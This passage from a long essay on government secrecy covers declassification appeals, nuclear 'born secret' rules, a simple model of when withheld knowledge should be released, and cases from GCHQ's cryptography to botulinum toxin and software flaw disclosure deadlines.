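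The 2026 notice requires agencies to rewrite their classification and declassification guides to reflect ISCAP's decisions and apply them to new requests. Agencies must tell the panel about other pending appeals that a ruling might affect, and requesters can also point these out. ISCAP's staff will ask agencies to confirm the changes, and ISOO's inspectors can check them. The panel also plans to look for appeals that could settle the status of a whole category of information at once.

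Correcting classification guides is probably the more valuable half of the reform, because a corrected guide affects every document that officials later mark from it. Suppose ISCAP decides that the number of aircraft at a closed airbase in 1965 is no longer sensitive. If the Air Force deletes that item from its guide, reviewers can release the number wherever it appears, and many pending appeals may become unnecessary.

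Whether the panel's rulings help with later documents will depend largely on how it writes them. A decision that only marks which lines to release may be too specific to help with the next document, a problem LLRX recognized when it asked whether these cases offer general lessons. A ruling that gives the reason, for instance that the base closed and no current base uses the same layout, is much easier to apply. Thomas promised that future rulings would be thorough about their effect on agency guidance, but he did not promise full opinions.

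### The records of the 9/11 Commission

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 finished its work in 2004 and wanted the public to see as much of its records as possible, but some of the most important stayed classified for 22 years. The way they were released shows what the appeals system can do and how much it helps when the White House is interested.

In 2012 ISCAP opened a case brought by the researcher Erik Larson, who sought the 9/11 Commission's record of its interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney. The panel released a redacted version in November 2022, as The Black Vault's *9/11 Commission Interview with President George W. Bush* recounts.

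The Public Interest Declassification Board also sought a 7,000-word summary that the commission had made of the President's Daily Briefs, the intelligence reports prepared each day for the president. The summary covered briefs on al-Qaida and related subjects from the three years before the attacks. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers 2026), a post on the Board's blog, explains that requesting all the briefs the commission had consulted would have required several agencies to examine a great many sensitive records. A summary could also help other people identify documents to request, since a requester must already know what she wants.

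The Board appealed to ISCAP for the summary in 2022. That same year, Congress directed the intelligence agencies to declassify information about the attacks as appropriate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The summary was still secret four years later.

On 30 June 2026 the Board wrote to President Trump about the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. The National Security Council then directed ISCAP to review the records, and the summary came out on 11 September, less than 11 weeks after the letter. Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) credits the release directly to the 2022 appeal. That is formally true, but the appeal had been pending for four years before the White House took an interest, and the timing suggests that this interest mattered more than the appeal.

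The same day, ISCAP released the commission's interviews with five senior officials, including Condoleezza Rice, who was National Security Advisor at the time of the attacks, and George Tenet, then director of the CIA. The Board also lists interviews with President Clinton and Vice President Gore among the commission's records, but does not describe them as released that day.

The CIA separately published about 70 items from the daily briefs themselves, so the public got much of the material the Board had thought too ambitious to request. The Associated Press' *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026) reported that this was the agency's largest single release of such documents. One item, from September 1998, warned that al-Qaida might fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city.

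Ynetnews' *Before 9/11, the warnings were there* (2026) found no dramatic revelations in the CIA's documents, which supported what the 9/11 Commission had published in 2004. This seems to be better evidence that most of the material could have been released sooner, since readers had known its substance for two decades, than that the long secrecy did no harm, as an official could argue. The agencies could have blacked out any passages that showed how the CIA got its information.

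Many relatives of 9/11 victims are suing Saudi Arabia over possible support for the hijackers, and at the anniversary ceremony some accused successive governments of protecting it. Attorney General Todd Blanche denied this in CBS News' *Blanche vows to release more 9/11 documents* (2026). He promised more records without giving a date, and said that some documents "are classified and they shouldn't be". People outside the government cannot test his denial because they cannot see which withheld records concern Saudi Arabia.

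An ordinary appellant could follow the Board's example by choosing a short, useful document. She couldn't copy the rest of its strategy, because the National Security Council is unlikely to press ISCAP to act faster for a historian seeking the release of a telegram from Jakarta.

### Should the reviewer come from another agency?

Steven Aftergood, who for many years ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, pointed out in *Reducing Government Secrecy: Finding What Works* (2009) that ISCAP had overturned agency decisions in most of the cases it heard. Its members held clearances, worked for national security departments and had no particular liking for openness, but they did not share the originating agency's interest in the secret. Aftergood concluded that reformers should extend the power to declassify beyond the agency that classified the information.

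This fits the imbalance of blame that makes reviewers cautious. A State Department official on the panel has less to fear from releasing a CIA document than a CIA reviewer does, and has no CIA colleagues to protect. Aftergood's argument also explains why the panel can be useful even though it isn't independent of the government. Critics of secrecy often assume it would have to be independent.

The agencies reply that outsiders don't know enough. A seemingly harmless remark about a minister's health might have come from his doctor, and only the officers who recruited the doctor would see that publishing it could get the doctor killed. The agency running an operation is also best placed to judge what adversaries already know and could combine with a new detail. The 2006 audit of withdrawn records partly supports this, since early reviewers had missed secrets belonging to other agencies.

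Presidents have given different weight to this argument. In 2003 President Bush let the director of central intelligence block ISCAP from declassifying information about intelligence sources and methods, unless the president overruled him. In 2009 President Obama removed that veto and gave the CIA a vote on its own information. The CIA can now explain to the panel why a remark about the minister is dangerous, but it has to persuade at least some of the other members.

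It seems better for ISCAP to hear the agency and then decide for itself. The agency's expertise is a reason to hear it, but would be a reason to let it decide only if nobody else could follow its explanation. ISCAP's members have clearances and can ask questions, and the 1963 telegram shows that they will keep a very old document secret to protect a source. The audit's findings mostly concern reviewers who released an agency's information without consulting it. ISCAP does consult the agency, though this takes time and adds to its long queue.

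The agencies' remaining argument is that a mistaken release can't be undone, and that a panel that overrules them three-quarters of the time will sometimes make one. Neither side has published much evidence on this. The agencies could strengthen their argument by describing, even in general terms, a case where an ISCAP release did damage.

### Courts and tribunals

In the United States, judges are more independent than ISCAP and order the release of far less classified information. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that courts handling FOIA cases could not question a classification. Congress changed this in 1974, over President Ford's veto, by letting judges examine classified documents in private and decide for themselves whether the agency had classified them properly.

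Judges rarely use that power fully. They give "substantial weight" to the agency's sworn explanation, and usually accept it if it appears logical or plausible. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court warned that a detail that seems trivial to a judge may matter a great deal to someone who knows the background. A requester can therefore lose even if the judge would personally have chosen to release the document.

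The exceptions tend to involve agencies that have undermined their own secrecy. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's Glomar reply about drone strikes. The president and other officials had discussed the strikes in public, and the judges found it implausible that the CIA had no interest in the subject. The CIA then had to admit that it held records, though it could still argue for withholding them.

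In Britain, most disputes go to specialists. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a requester who has asked the department to reconsider can then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. Either side can appeal the Commissioner's decision to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge often sits with lay members who know the field. The tribunal can re-examine the facts, substitute its own decision, and hear secret evidence in a closed session without the requester.

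The British system lets these specialists decide much less. The act does not apply to the intelligence services, and it gives other departments an absolute exemption for information that the services supplied. For other national security information, the department must weigh secrecy against the public interest in release. A minister can certify that national security requires the exemption, and the tribunal can then cancel the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it.

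| | ISCAP | US federal court | UK First-tier Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials from several agencies | A judge | A judge, often with lay members |
| Usual question | Does the information still need to be classified? | Is the agency's explanation plausible? | Was the refusal correct? |
| Main limit | Slow, and no power over nuclear weapons information | Defers to the agency | Ministerial certificates and exempt intelligence services |
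| Who can overrule it | The president | A higher court | A higher court |

British ministers can also veto some disclosure orders, much as the American president can overrule ISCAP, but a court can review the veto. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not veto the release of Prince Charles's letters to ministers merely because he disagreed with the tribunal's decision.

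The comparison suggests that the question a reviewer may decide matters at least as much as the reviewer's independence. American judges have lifetime tenure, but they review whether the agency was reasonable and usually find that it was. ISCAP's members still work for their departments, yet they often conclude that a document should no longer be secret, because that is the question they are asked to decide. A country designing an appeal could give that question to a body as independent as a court and as well informed as ISCAP, with enough staff to answer within a year or two.

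## Information whose danger does not fade with time

Most of the tools described so far depend on secrets becoming less sensitive with age. Disclosing a working weapon design does not become less dangerous merely because time passes. Laws on weapons knowledge therefore rarely treat age as a reason for release, but governments have released a good deal of that knowledge anyway.

### Restricted Data and the "born secret" doctrine

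The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear secrets in a separate category called Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has since released or moved to another category.

Under the executive order, information becomes secret only if an official decides that it should, whereas the Act requires no decision. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) explains that all data meeting the definition are "born classified" and stay classified indefinitely unless an authorized official releases them. People often call this the "born secret" doctrine.

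The doctrine even applies to ideas the government has never seen. Suppose a physicist at a private company, with no government contract, thinks of a cheaper way to enrich uranium. The Act can make her idea secret even though the government does not own or control it, which the executive order could not do. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), allow only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to classify such private information, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but the notice need not reveal any details.

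The rules also soften the doctrine a little. New information that fits the definition is only presumed secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether it should be. The director starts from two lists. Detailed weapon designs are presumed secret "whether in the active stockpile or retired", which is about as clear a rejection of age as a regulation could contain. Basic science, most civilian reactor technology, and the date, place and approximate size of American nuclear tests are presumed open. The director then weighs seven criteria, which fall into three groups:

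| What the director weighs | Criteria in the rules |
|---|---|
| Whether secrecy still achieves anything | Whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would discredit the system |
| The harm from publication | Whether it would expose US weapons to countermeasures, help another country's weapons program, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations |
| The benefit of publication | Whether it would help public discussion, education or economic growth, or make government programs cheaper or more acceptable to the public |

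The director cannot classify information if significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy. The department applies the same criteria when it considers releasing information, and none of them refers to the information's age.

Documents containing Restricted Data are never declassified automatically. Instead, the department must review its classification guides at least every five years and release any item that no longer meets the criteria. Anyone can also propose that it declassify a piece of information. A proposal has to describe the information but doesn't have to identify a document, so it requires less of an outsider than a mandatory declassification review request does.

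The rules on appeals are much weaker, because ISCAP has no power here. A cleared employee who thinks an item should not be secret can challenge it, but the last appeal goes to the director of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, the same official who decides whether to declassify Restricted Data. A requester can still sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy tried to add expiry clauses to 28 sets of regulations through *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The rules on Restricted Data would have lapsed in July 2031 unless the secretary extended them. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after receiving adverse comments, as Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reported, but left a companion proposal open.

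An expiry clause in the rules would have worked against openness. It would have ended the criteria for release, the five-year reviews and the public's right to make proposals, while the Act, which imposes the secrecy, stayed in force. The Act does require a continuous review of Restricted Data, but without the rules, outsiders would have had little idea how the department was supposed to conduct it.

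### Weapon designs under the executive order and in French law

Weapons knowledge outside the Act, such as the design of chemical and biological weapons, comes under the executive order and its 75-year exception for "key design concepts".

The exception is narrow. Suppose a 1960 file on a chemical shell contains the design, the manufacturer's invoices and the names of the staff who tested it. The design can stay secret past the 50-year deadline without further approval, but keeping the invoices and names secret would require it.

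A 75-year limit matches the danger of a nerve agent no better than a 25-year one. It is still useful because someone eventually has to review the design and argue for keeping it secret, even if that argument nearly always succeeds. The Act does not require such a decision about any particular nuclear secret, although the five-year review of guides should have a similar effect.

France has gone further than either American regime. Its heritage code, as reproduced in MSH Mondes' *Article L213 2 CP* (2020), prohibits, with no time limit, consulting public archives if doing so could spread information that would help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or others of similar destructive power.

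France introduced a permanent bar on releasing weapon designs in a 2008 reform that otherwise made many archives easier to access. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government explained that it was shortening the closure of personnel files from 120 years to 75 and of medical records from 150 years to 120. It had also considered a permanent bar for documents that could put people in danger, but settled on a fixed period. This distinction is sensible because a person whom a file could endanger will eventually die, while a weapon design can remain dangerous after everyone connected with it has died.

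The word "locate" fits a permanent bar less well. Knowing where an army stored its warheads in 1965 doesn't help anyone find them once the army has moved them, but a cautious archivist could still apply the bar to a file that records the old location. The code also closes archives, not just the dangerous passages in them, so under its wording a historian could lose access to a whole file on nuclear policy because of one technical annex.

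In 2021 France added a category between records that open after the usual 50 years and records that stay closed permanently. *Accès archives classifiées* (2021), from the Service historique de la Défense, which keeps the French military archives, describes four kinds of purely technical documents that remain sensitive despite their age. The government can keep these documents closed for more than 50 years. One kind covers the technical features of highly sensitive sites, such as military installations, civil nuclear plants and dams. Information about a dam's weak points is dangerous only while the dam is standing, so these documents need a longer time limit but not permanent closure.

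### How nuclear secrets get released

The Department of Energy releases nuclear secrets by topic. An authorized official signs a decision that a certain kind of information "can be published without undue risk". The department then changes its guides, and reviewers can clear that information wherever they find it. Releasing Formerly Restricted Data, a related category that covers the military use of nuclear weapons, also requires the Defense Department's agreement.

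A topic can be very narrow. Moury's *Declassification Determination* used one sentence to release the results that one computer code produced for certain fusion experiments, and only for experiments whose targets were already unclassified. A topic can also be a number that quickly goes out of date. According to an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists, in November 2004 the government declassified the number of strategic warheads it had deployed at the end of 2003. It could release the number within a year because a warhead count, unlike a design, does not help anyone build a warhead.

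The history of inertial confinement fusion shows how a larger subject becomes public. Researchers use lasers to compress and heat a small amount of fuel until its atoms fuse. The work may one day produce energy, but some of the physics also applies to hydrogen bombs, so the United States kept much of the research secret. Scientists at Livermore, the weapons laboratory with the most powerful laser for this work, could report their progress only in general terms.

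Meanwhile, researchers abroad were publishing on laser fusion. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy Is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that the Department of Energy decided in December 1993 to release parts of the program and cited the foreign publications in its announcement. Researchers in Japan and Germany could then see the American results in detail. The physics was no safer than it had been a year earlier, but keeping it secret protected less and less.

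That release was part of an "openness initiative" that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began the same month, when she disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret. In 1995 the department asked Albert Narath to lead a review of everything it classified. His group went through more than 50 headquarters guides, which had about 800 local guides under them. It recommended releasing 62 topics and tightening protection for 137 others.

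Narath's group did not want to release weapon designs. It wrote that "there is no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design", and that information America considers outdated can still help terrorists or countries without nuclear weapons. Members of the public who commented on the review mostly agreed. They wanted "high fences" around the truly dangerous material and much else released.

The recommendations took effect slowly. The Department of Energy finished its report on the review in January 1997, and in its report for 2000 it attributed a large rise in declassification actions in 1998 to the review. Releasing a topic also doesn't open any files by itself. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) reported that the department held about 280 million classified pages, ten times what it had estimated less than two years earlier, and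 was producing classified documents faster than it was declassifying them. Congress later added to the work by requiring agencies to check old files for nuclear secrets before opening them.

The public also needs to know which topics are open. For years the department published a list of every declassification decision since 1946. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009), the department marked the last edition, dated 2002, "Official Use Only" and released it only when the Federation filed a request. It is strange to withhold a list of things that are no longer secret, and scientists without it may avoid subjects they are free to discuss.

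Narath's group also wanted to end the "born secret" doctrine by limiting Restricted Data to information that the Secretary of Energy had designated. Meserve (1997), who led an outside panel advising the department, also recommended that information should become secret only when the government acts to make it so. The definition in the current rules still begins with "all data", so the doctrine remains in place nearly 30 years after both proposals.

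### A simple model of when to stop withholding

If age doesn't determine when a secret should end, the most useful candidate is independent rediscovery, where someone else arrives at the knowledge without access to the withheld version. Secrecy can't prevent that, and it achieves much less afterwards.

Suppose that *h* is the harm that a year of public access would do if nobody else had the knowledge, and that *c* is the cost of withholding it for a year. Let *r* be the chance that rediscovery has already made secrecy pointless. The holder should keep withholding as long as

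*h*(1 − *r*) > *c*

The left side is the harm that secrecy can still be expected to prevent. The Department of Energy's criteria already cover similar factors. Whether experts already know the information affects *r*, its usefulness to an enemy affects *h*, and the lost benefit to science and public debate is part of *c*.

If *h* is 100 and *c* is 20, in any unit, the holder should release the knowledge once *r* reaches 80 percent, because the remaining 20 percent chance that secrecy still works is then worth 20, the same as *c*. If the chance of rediscovery is 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody has found the knowledge is 90 percent after one year, 81 percent after two, and 20 percent after about 15. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, it falls to 20 percent after a little more than two years. In general, with a yearly chance *p*, the wait in years is ln(*h*/*c*) divided by −ln(1 −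 *p*).

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Wait if *h* = 100 | Wait if *h* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 years | 389 years |
| 5% | 31 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 15 years | 37 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *h*, *r* or *c* for a real weapon secret. In the table, the wait depends much more on how fast others are catching up than on how bad the harm would be. At 10 percent a year, making the harm ten times worse only slightly more than doubles the wait. Arguments about secrecy focus mostly on harm, which may be the wrong emphasis.

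The cost of withholding any one secret is also hard to estimate. The executive summary of the 1995 review, published by the National Academies, gives the department's estimate that classification directly cost nearly $100 million a year, and suggests that the indirect costs were probably several times larger. These estimates cover all the department's secrets together.

Estimates of *r* depend on the kind of secret. Narath's group distinguished plans and decisions, scientific facts, and techniques. An adversary can steal a war plan but can't work it out in a laboratory, so *r* stays near zero. A skilled investigator can eventually find any scientific fact, although facts that come from exploding a nuclear weapon are very expensive to find. Techniques are the least predictable because several methods may do the same job. A well-funded team could miss the secret one for decades while a clever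 rival quickly finds another that works just as well.

The model also holds the yearly chance of rediscovery and the harm, *h*, constant. In practice, the chance of rediscovery usually rises as a field advances, and a defense could reduce the harm. A holder who is unsure about these figures has some reason to wait and reassess, because release, unlike withholding, is permanent.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that secrecy serves no purpose once someone else has rediscovered the information. If one rival government finds a dangerous technique and keeps it secret, publication could still give it to everyone else. Narath's group argued that information could deserve protection even after a leak or an independent discovery, and that less advanced countries might take much longer to catch up if every advanced country kept the secret.

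To add this to the model, suppose that publishing the knowledge after a rival has found it would still do a share *s* of the original harm. The expected harm from release is then *h*(1 − *r*) + *shr*. If *s* is 10 percent, the wait in the first example grows from 15 years to about 21. If *s* is more than 20 percent, the expected harm never falls to 20 and the holder should never release the knowledge on these grounds alone. Permanent secrecy can therefore be reasonable for a weapon design, but only because so many other people would still lack it after one rival succeeded.

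### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that unlocks it. Much of the internet's security now depends on this idea.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published RSA, a practical version, the following year. But James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had already developed similar methods at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates their secret work to 1973, although Ellis had written about the basic idea in 1970. GCHQ disclosed none of it until December 1997.

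Outsiders therefore took between three and seven years to repeat GCHQ's work, depending on which step is counted. One case can't establish a yearly rate, and the sample is biased because the public may never hear of secrets that nobody rediscovers. But the case suggests that the higher rates in the table are realistic for mathematics, which doesn't require uranium or a test site.

After 1976, *r* for the general idea was effectively 1. Diffie and Hellman had published it openly, so releasing GCHQ's version would have given nobody new access to it, and the share *s* was also close to zero. Under the model, GCHQ should have released the general idea in 1976 and the part that matched RSA in 1977, but it waited about two decades longer.

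The best defense of the delay is that GCHQ had a second secret: how much it knew about cryptography and what it did with that knowledge. This could have stayed sensitive after the method became public, but secrets about an agency's activities do become less sensitive with time. An agency that withholds a method should have to say whether it is protecting the method or its own interest in the method, because once others rediscover the method, only the agency's interest may still be worth hiding.

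GCHQ also seems to have underestimated the harm of keeping its idea secret. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that its researchers did not see the idea as a way to distribute keys, and did not think of digital signatures at all. People trying to protect business and private messages saw these uses at once, but people working for the military had no reason to look for them. In the model, a holder that underestimates this harm by setting *c* at 1 instead of 20 waits about 44 years instead of 15. GCHQ could not weigh benefits that nobody there had imagined, and it could not ask outsiders who might have imagined them without revealing the secret.

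The secrecy did the world little harm only because others found the idea so quickly, but the harm to the inventors was more lasting. ETHW's *Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, a proposal for a commemorative plaque, notes that by 1997 the public credit had gone to the people who rediscovered it. Diffie was ready to accept that GCHQ had invented it in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The documents, six papers written between 1970 and 1987, came out gradually. The Aperiodical describes how a later director of GCHQ published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany a speech at MIT.

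GCHQ could see that academics had overtaken it because they published their work. It would have found it much harder to tell whether another intelligence agency had made the same discovery. Schneier wrote that nobody outside the US National Security Agency knew whether it had developed public-key cryptography before learning of the idea from the British or the academics. Holders of secrets will therefore tend to underestimate *r*, because the rivals they worry about most are also the least likely to announce a discovery.

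### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which a private author's description of a weapon could be Restricted Data even if he had never seen a classified document. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, temporarily barred publication on 9 March and extended the ban later that month with a preliminary injunction.

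Judge Warren reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in *Time*'s *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. In the model's terms, he weighed a large *c* against a practically unlimited *h*. If *h* has no limit, any chance that secrecy still works is enough to justify secrecy, and evidence about rediscovery can't change the result.

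If *h* is very large but finite, the wait is long but does end. If the harm in the first example were a million instead of 100, the wait at 10 percent a year would be about 103 years. By 1979 the United States had known how to build a hydrogen bomb for more than 25 years, and several other countries had built their own, so what others already knew deserved more weight than a comparison of the two mistakes gives it.

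The magazine's side offered affidavits from scientists on that question, which are reproduced in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive*. The scientists wrote that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could reach the idea from public documents and ordinary reasoning.

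Their argument is strong, but the government could answer it. "Many competent scientists could work it out" is a claim about *r*. The government could accept it and still argue that a magazine would give the idea to people who were not competent scientists, or would save a foreign weapons program from testing several wrong ideas, which is a claim about *s*. How much this would help readers depends on what else they lack. Narath's group later concluded that secrecy can delay a country's first nuclear weapon but cannot prevent it, and that it does more to slow the development of advanced weapons. Since a hydrogen bomb is an advanced weapon, this conclusion gives the government's worry some support.

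After newspapers published the information, the government abandoned its efforts, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The injunction had delayed publication by about eight months. The case ended before any appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally use the "born secret" doctrine to silence a private author, and that question is still unsettled.

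The lawsuit probably also made the secret easier to find. The Department of Energy's current rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data to comment on the accuracy of anything in print, because a comment could confirm that it is right. Suing a magazine over an article has much the same effect, but more publicly. An official who discovers that an outsider has worked out a dangerous secret therefore has a difficult choice, since ignoring the article may let it spread and trying to suppress it gives readers a reason to take it seriously.

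There is no public evidence that the article helped anyone build a bomb. This counts only slightly in favor of publication, because a government that had used the article for a secret weapons program would be very unlikely to admit it.

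## Releasing information once a defence exists

Secrecy is pointless once others have independently rediscovered the knowledge, and it can also become unnecessary once a defence exists. In the model's first example, where *h* is 100 and *c* is 20, an antidote that cut *h* to 10 would bring the harm below the loss from withholding, and the holder should release the knowledge even if nobody else had found it. The defence may arrive after six weeks or never, so the age of the secret is a poor guide to when to release it.

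Someone must be assigned to look for the defence, as with an end event in a classification order. In a well-documented case from biology, nobody was assigned to do this.

### Botulinum "type H"

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case terrorists use it. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of the toxin in over 40 years, which they had found in a sample from a sick baby and called type H. In their tests on mice, none of the antitoxins for the seven known types neutralized it.

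The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to publish gene sequences, but it let the scientists who found a new botulinum toxin withhold its sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, reported in *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* that the journal planned to publish the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin.

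Withholding the sequence was Arnon's idea, and the journal's editors agreed to it, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). Readers could easily conclude that the government had made the decision, because the journal's editorial stated that the authors had received approval after consulting federal agencies. The California department also indicated to reporters that it had acted at the agencies' request, which it later admitted was wrong. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote for the Department of Health and Human Services that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

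| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks Arnon for the bacteria |
| May 2012 | Officials from several agencies meet Arnon and ask again |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the bacteria |
| December 2014 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists publish the sequence |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their antitoxin tests |

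The tests showed that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) explained that type H was a natural hybrid of two known toxins, and that the part the immune system recognizes closely resembled one the antitoxin already covered. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's study, guessed that the Californians had used an older, weaker antitoxin. The condition for release had therefore probably been met when the papers came out, although nobody knew it. The CDC waited at least two years for the bacteria and then needed less than a year to find out.

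The FDA scientists knew the CDC's preliminary results and had consulted the CDC before they published the sequence, according to CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*, so their decision to publish looks sound. But other scientists couldn't read the evidence for that decision until the CDC's results appeared in print six months later, in June.

Federal officials had complained about the delay since 2012, when Michael Kurilla of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote to Arnon that the country might have a serious gap in its defenses. Outside specialists couldn't tell whether the toxin was new, and Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked whether it was just a hybrid. He told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. When he asked Arnon for it, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

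Paul Keim, a former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence. But he argued that other laboratories could have been given the bacteria sooner and the sequence in confidence. Instead, researchers had to work out the sequence again. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or attaching a sunset clause that would force its eventual release.

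The California department replied that it rarely dealt with national security and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. That is a fair reason not to publish the sequence, but it hardly justifies keeping the bacteria from the laboratories that could test the antitoxin.

In Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps*, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier asked why the team had not held back the papers until an antitoxin existed. One of the papers' reviewers had made a similar suggestion. Waiting would have avoided advertising a gap in the country's defenses, but it might have prolonged the secrecy. The CDC had asked for the bacteria in vain since 2011 and got them about three months after the papers appeared, and the publicity may have helped.

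### Two reviews of the bird flu papers

Fouchier had faced a similar dispute in late 2011, when his team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to publish studies of altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had funded both studies and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended removing key details because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Only selected scientists would have received the full papers.

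Both teams then revised their papers and briefed the board, which met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that the board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper. The health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April, and the papers came out in May and June.

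The board reversed its position because it judged that the revised data would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature. No new vaccine or drug prompted the change. The board still saw some risk of misuse, according to dvm360's *Avian flu studies are fit to print, says US biosecurity board*.

Practical difficulties may have mattered too. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who sat on the board, wrote that policymakers had no way to share the details with selected scientists without classifying them. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions American and Dutch export rules as one obstacle to such sharing. If the limited release the board first wanted was impossible, it had to choose between publishing everything and near-total secrecy.

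The second review came within four months, largely because a standing body could reconsider the question. A third of its members still disagreed with the rest about Fouchier's paper after reading the same revisions. A condition such as "once publication is safe" would therefore not have resolved the disagreement, but a laboratory can test a condition such as "once the stockpiled antitoxin neutralizes the toxin".

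### How researchers disclose software flaws

Security researchers have much more practice than biologists at releasing information once a defence exists, because software makers produce defences all the time. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to release a fix, often 90 days. The finder publishes the details after the fix is released, or when the time runs out.

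Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, long followed a rule it called 90+30. A software maker had 90 days to release a fix, and users had 30 days from its release to install it before Project Zero published the details. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw fixed on day 47 are published on day 77. If there was no fix by day 90, Project Zero published anyway, although it could allow 14 extra days for a fix that was nearly ready. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had seven days instead of 90.

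For over a decade, Google's researchers let makers decide how long to take to fix a flaw, following the older view that publishing before a fix exposes users needlessly. Many fixes took more than six months, and some makers never fixed the flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). After Project Zero introduced deadlines, one maker's response time improved by 40 percent. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5 percent of 2,131 flaws by the deadline, and Project Zero had published 95 without a fix.

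The case for a deadline is that a maker who expects publication will usually fix the flaw first. This holds even if publication itself does not benefit users. Exceptions weaken that expectation, and Google had granted only ten in 2,103 cases. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two well-known processor flaws.

Google also defended publishing the few unfixed flaws. It argued that turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill that anyone able to do it could find other flaws without help. AI has weakened this argument. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Project Zero itself wrote that language models had made attackers faster at finding and exploiting flaws. In the model's terms, AI raises *r*, the chance that someone has already found the flaw, which favors shorter secrecy. But it also raises *s*, the harm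 that publication would still add, because more people can turn a published report into an attack.

Those who favor waiting also point to the workload of the people who fix flaws. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that short deadlines would make maintainers of open-source software "burn out and give up". Some software makers told Google that tight deadlines push them to fix the reported flaw before a worse one.

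### Shorter deadlines for flaws that AI systems find

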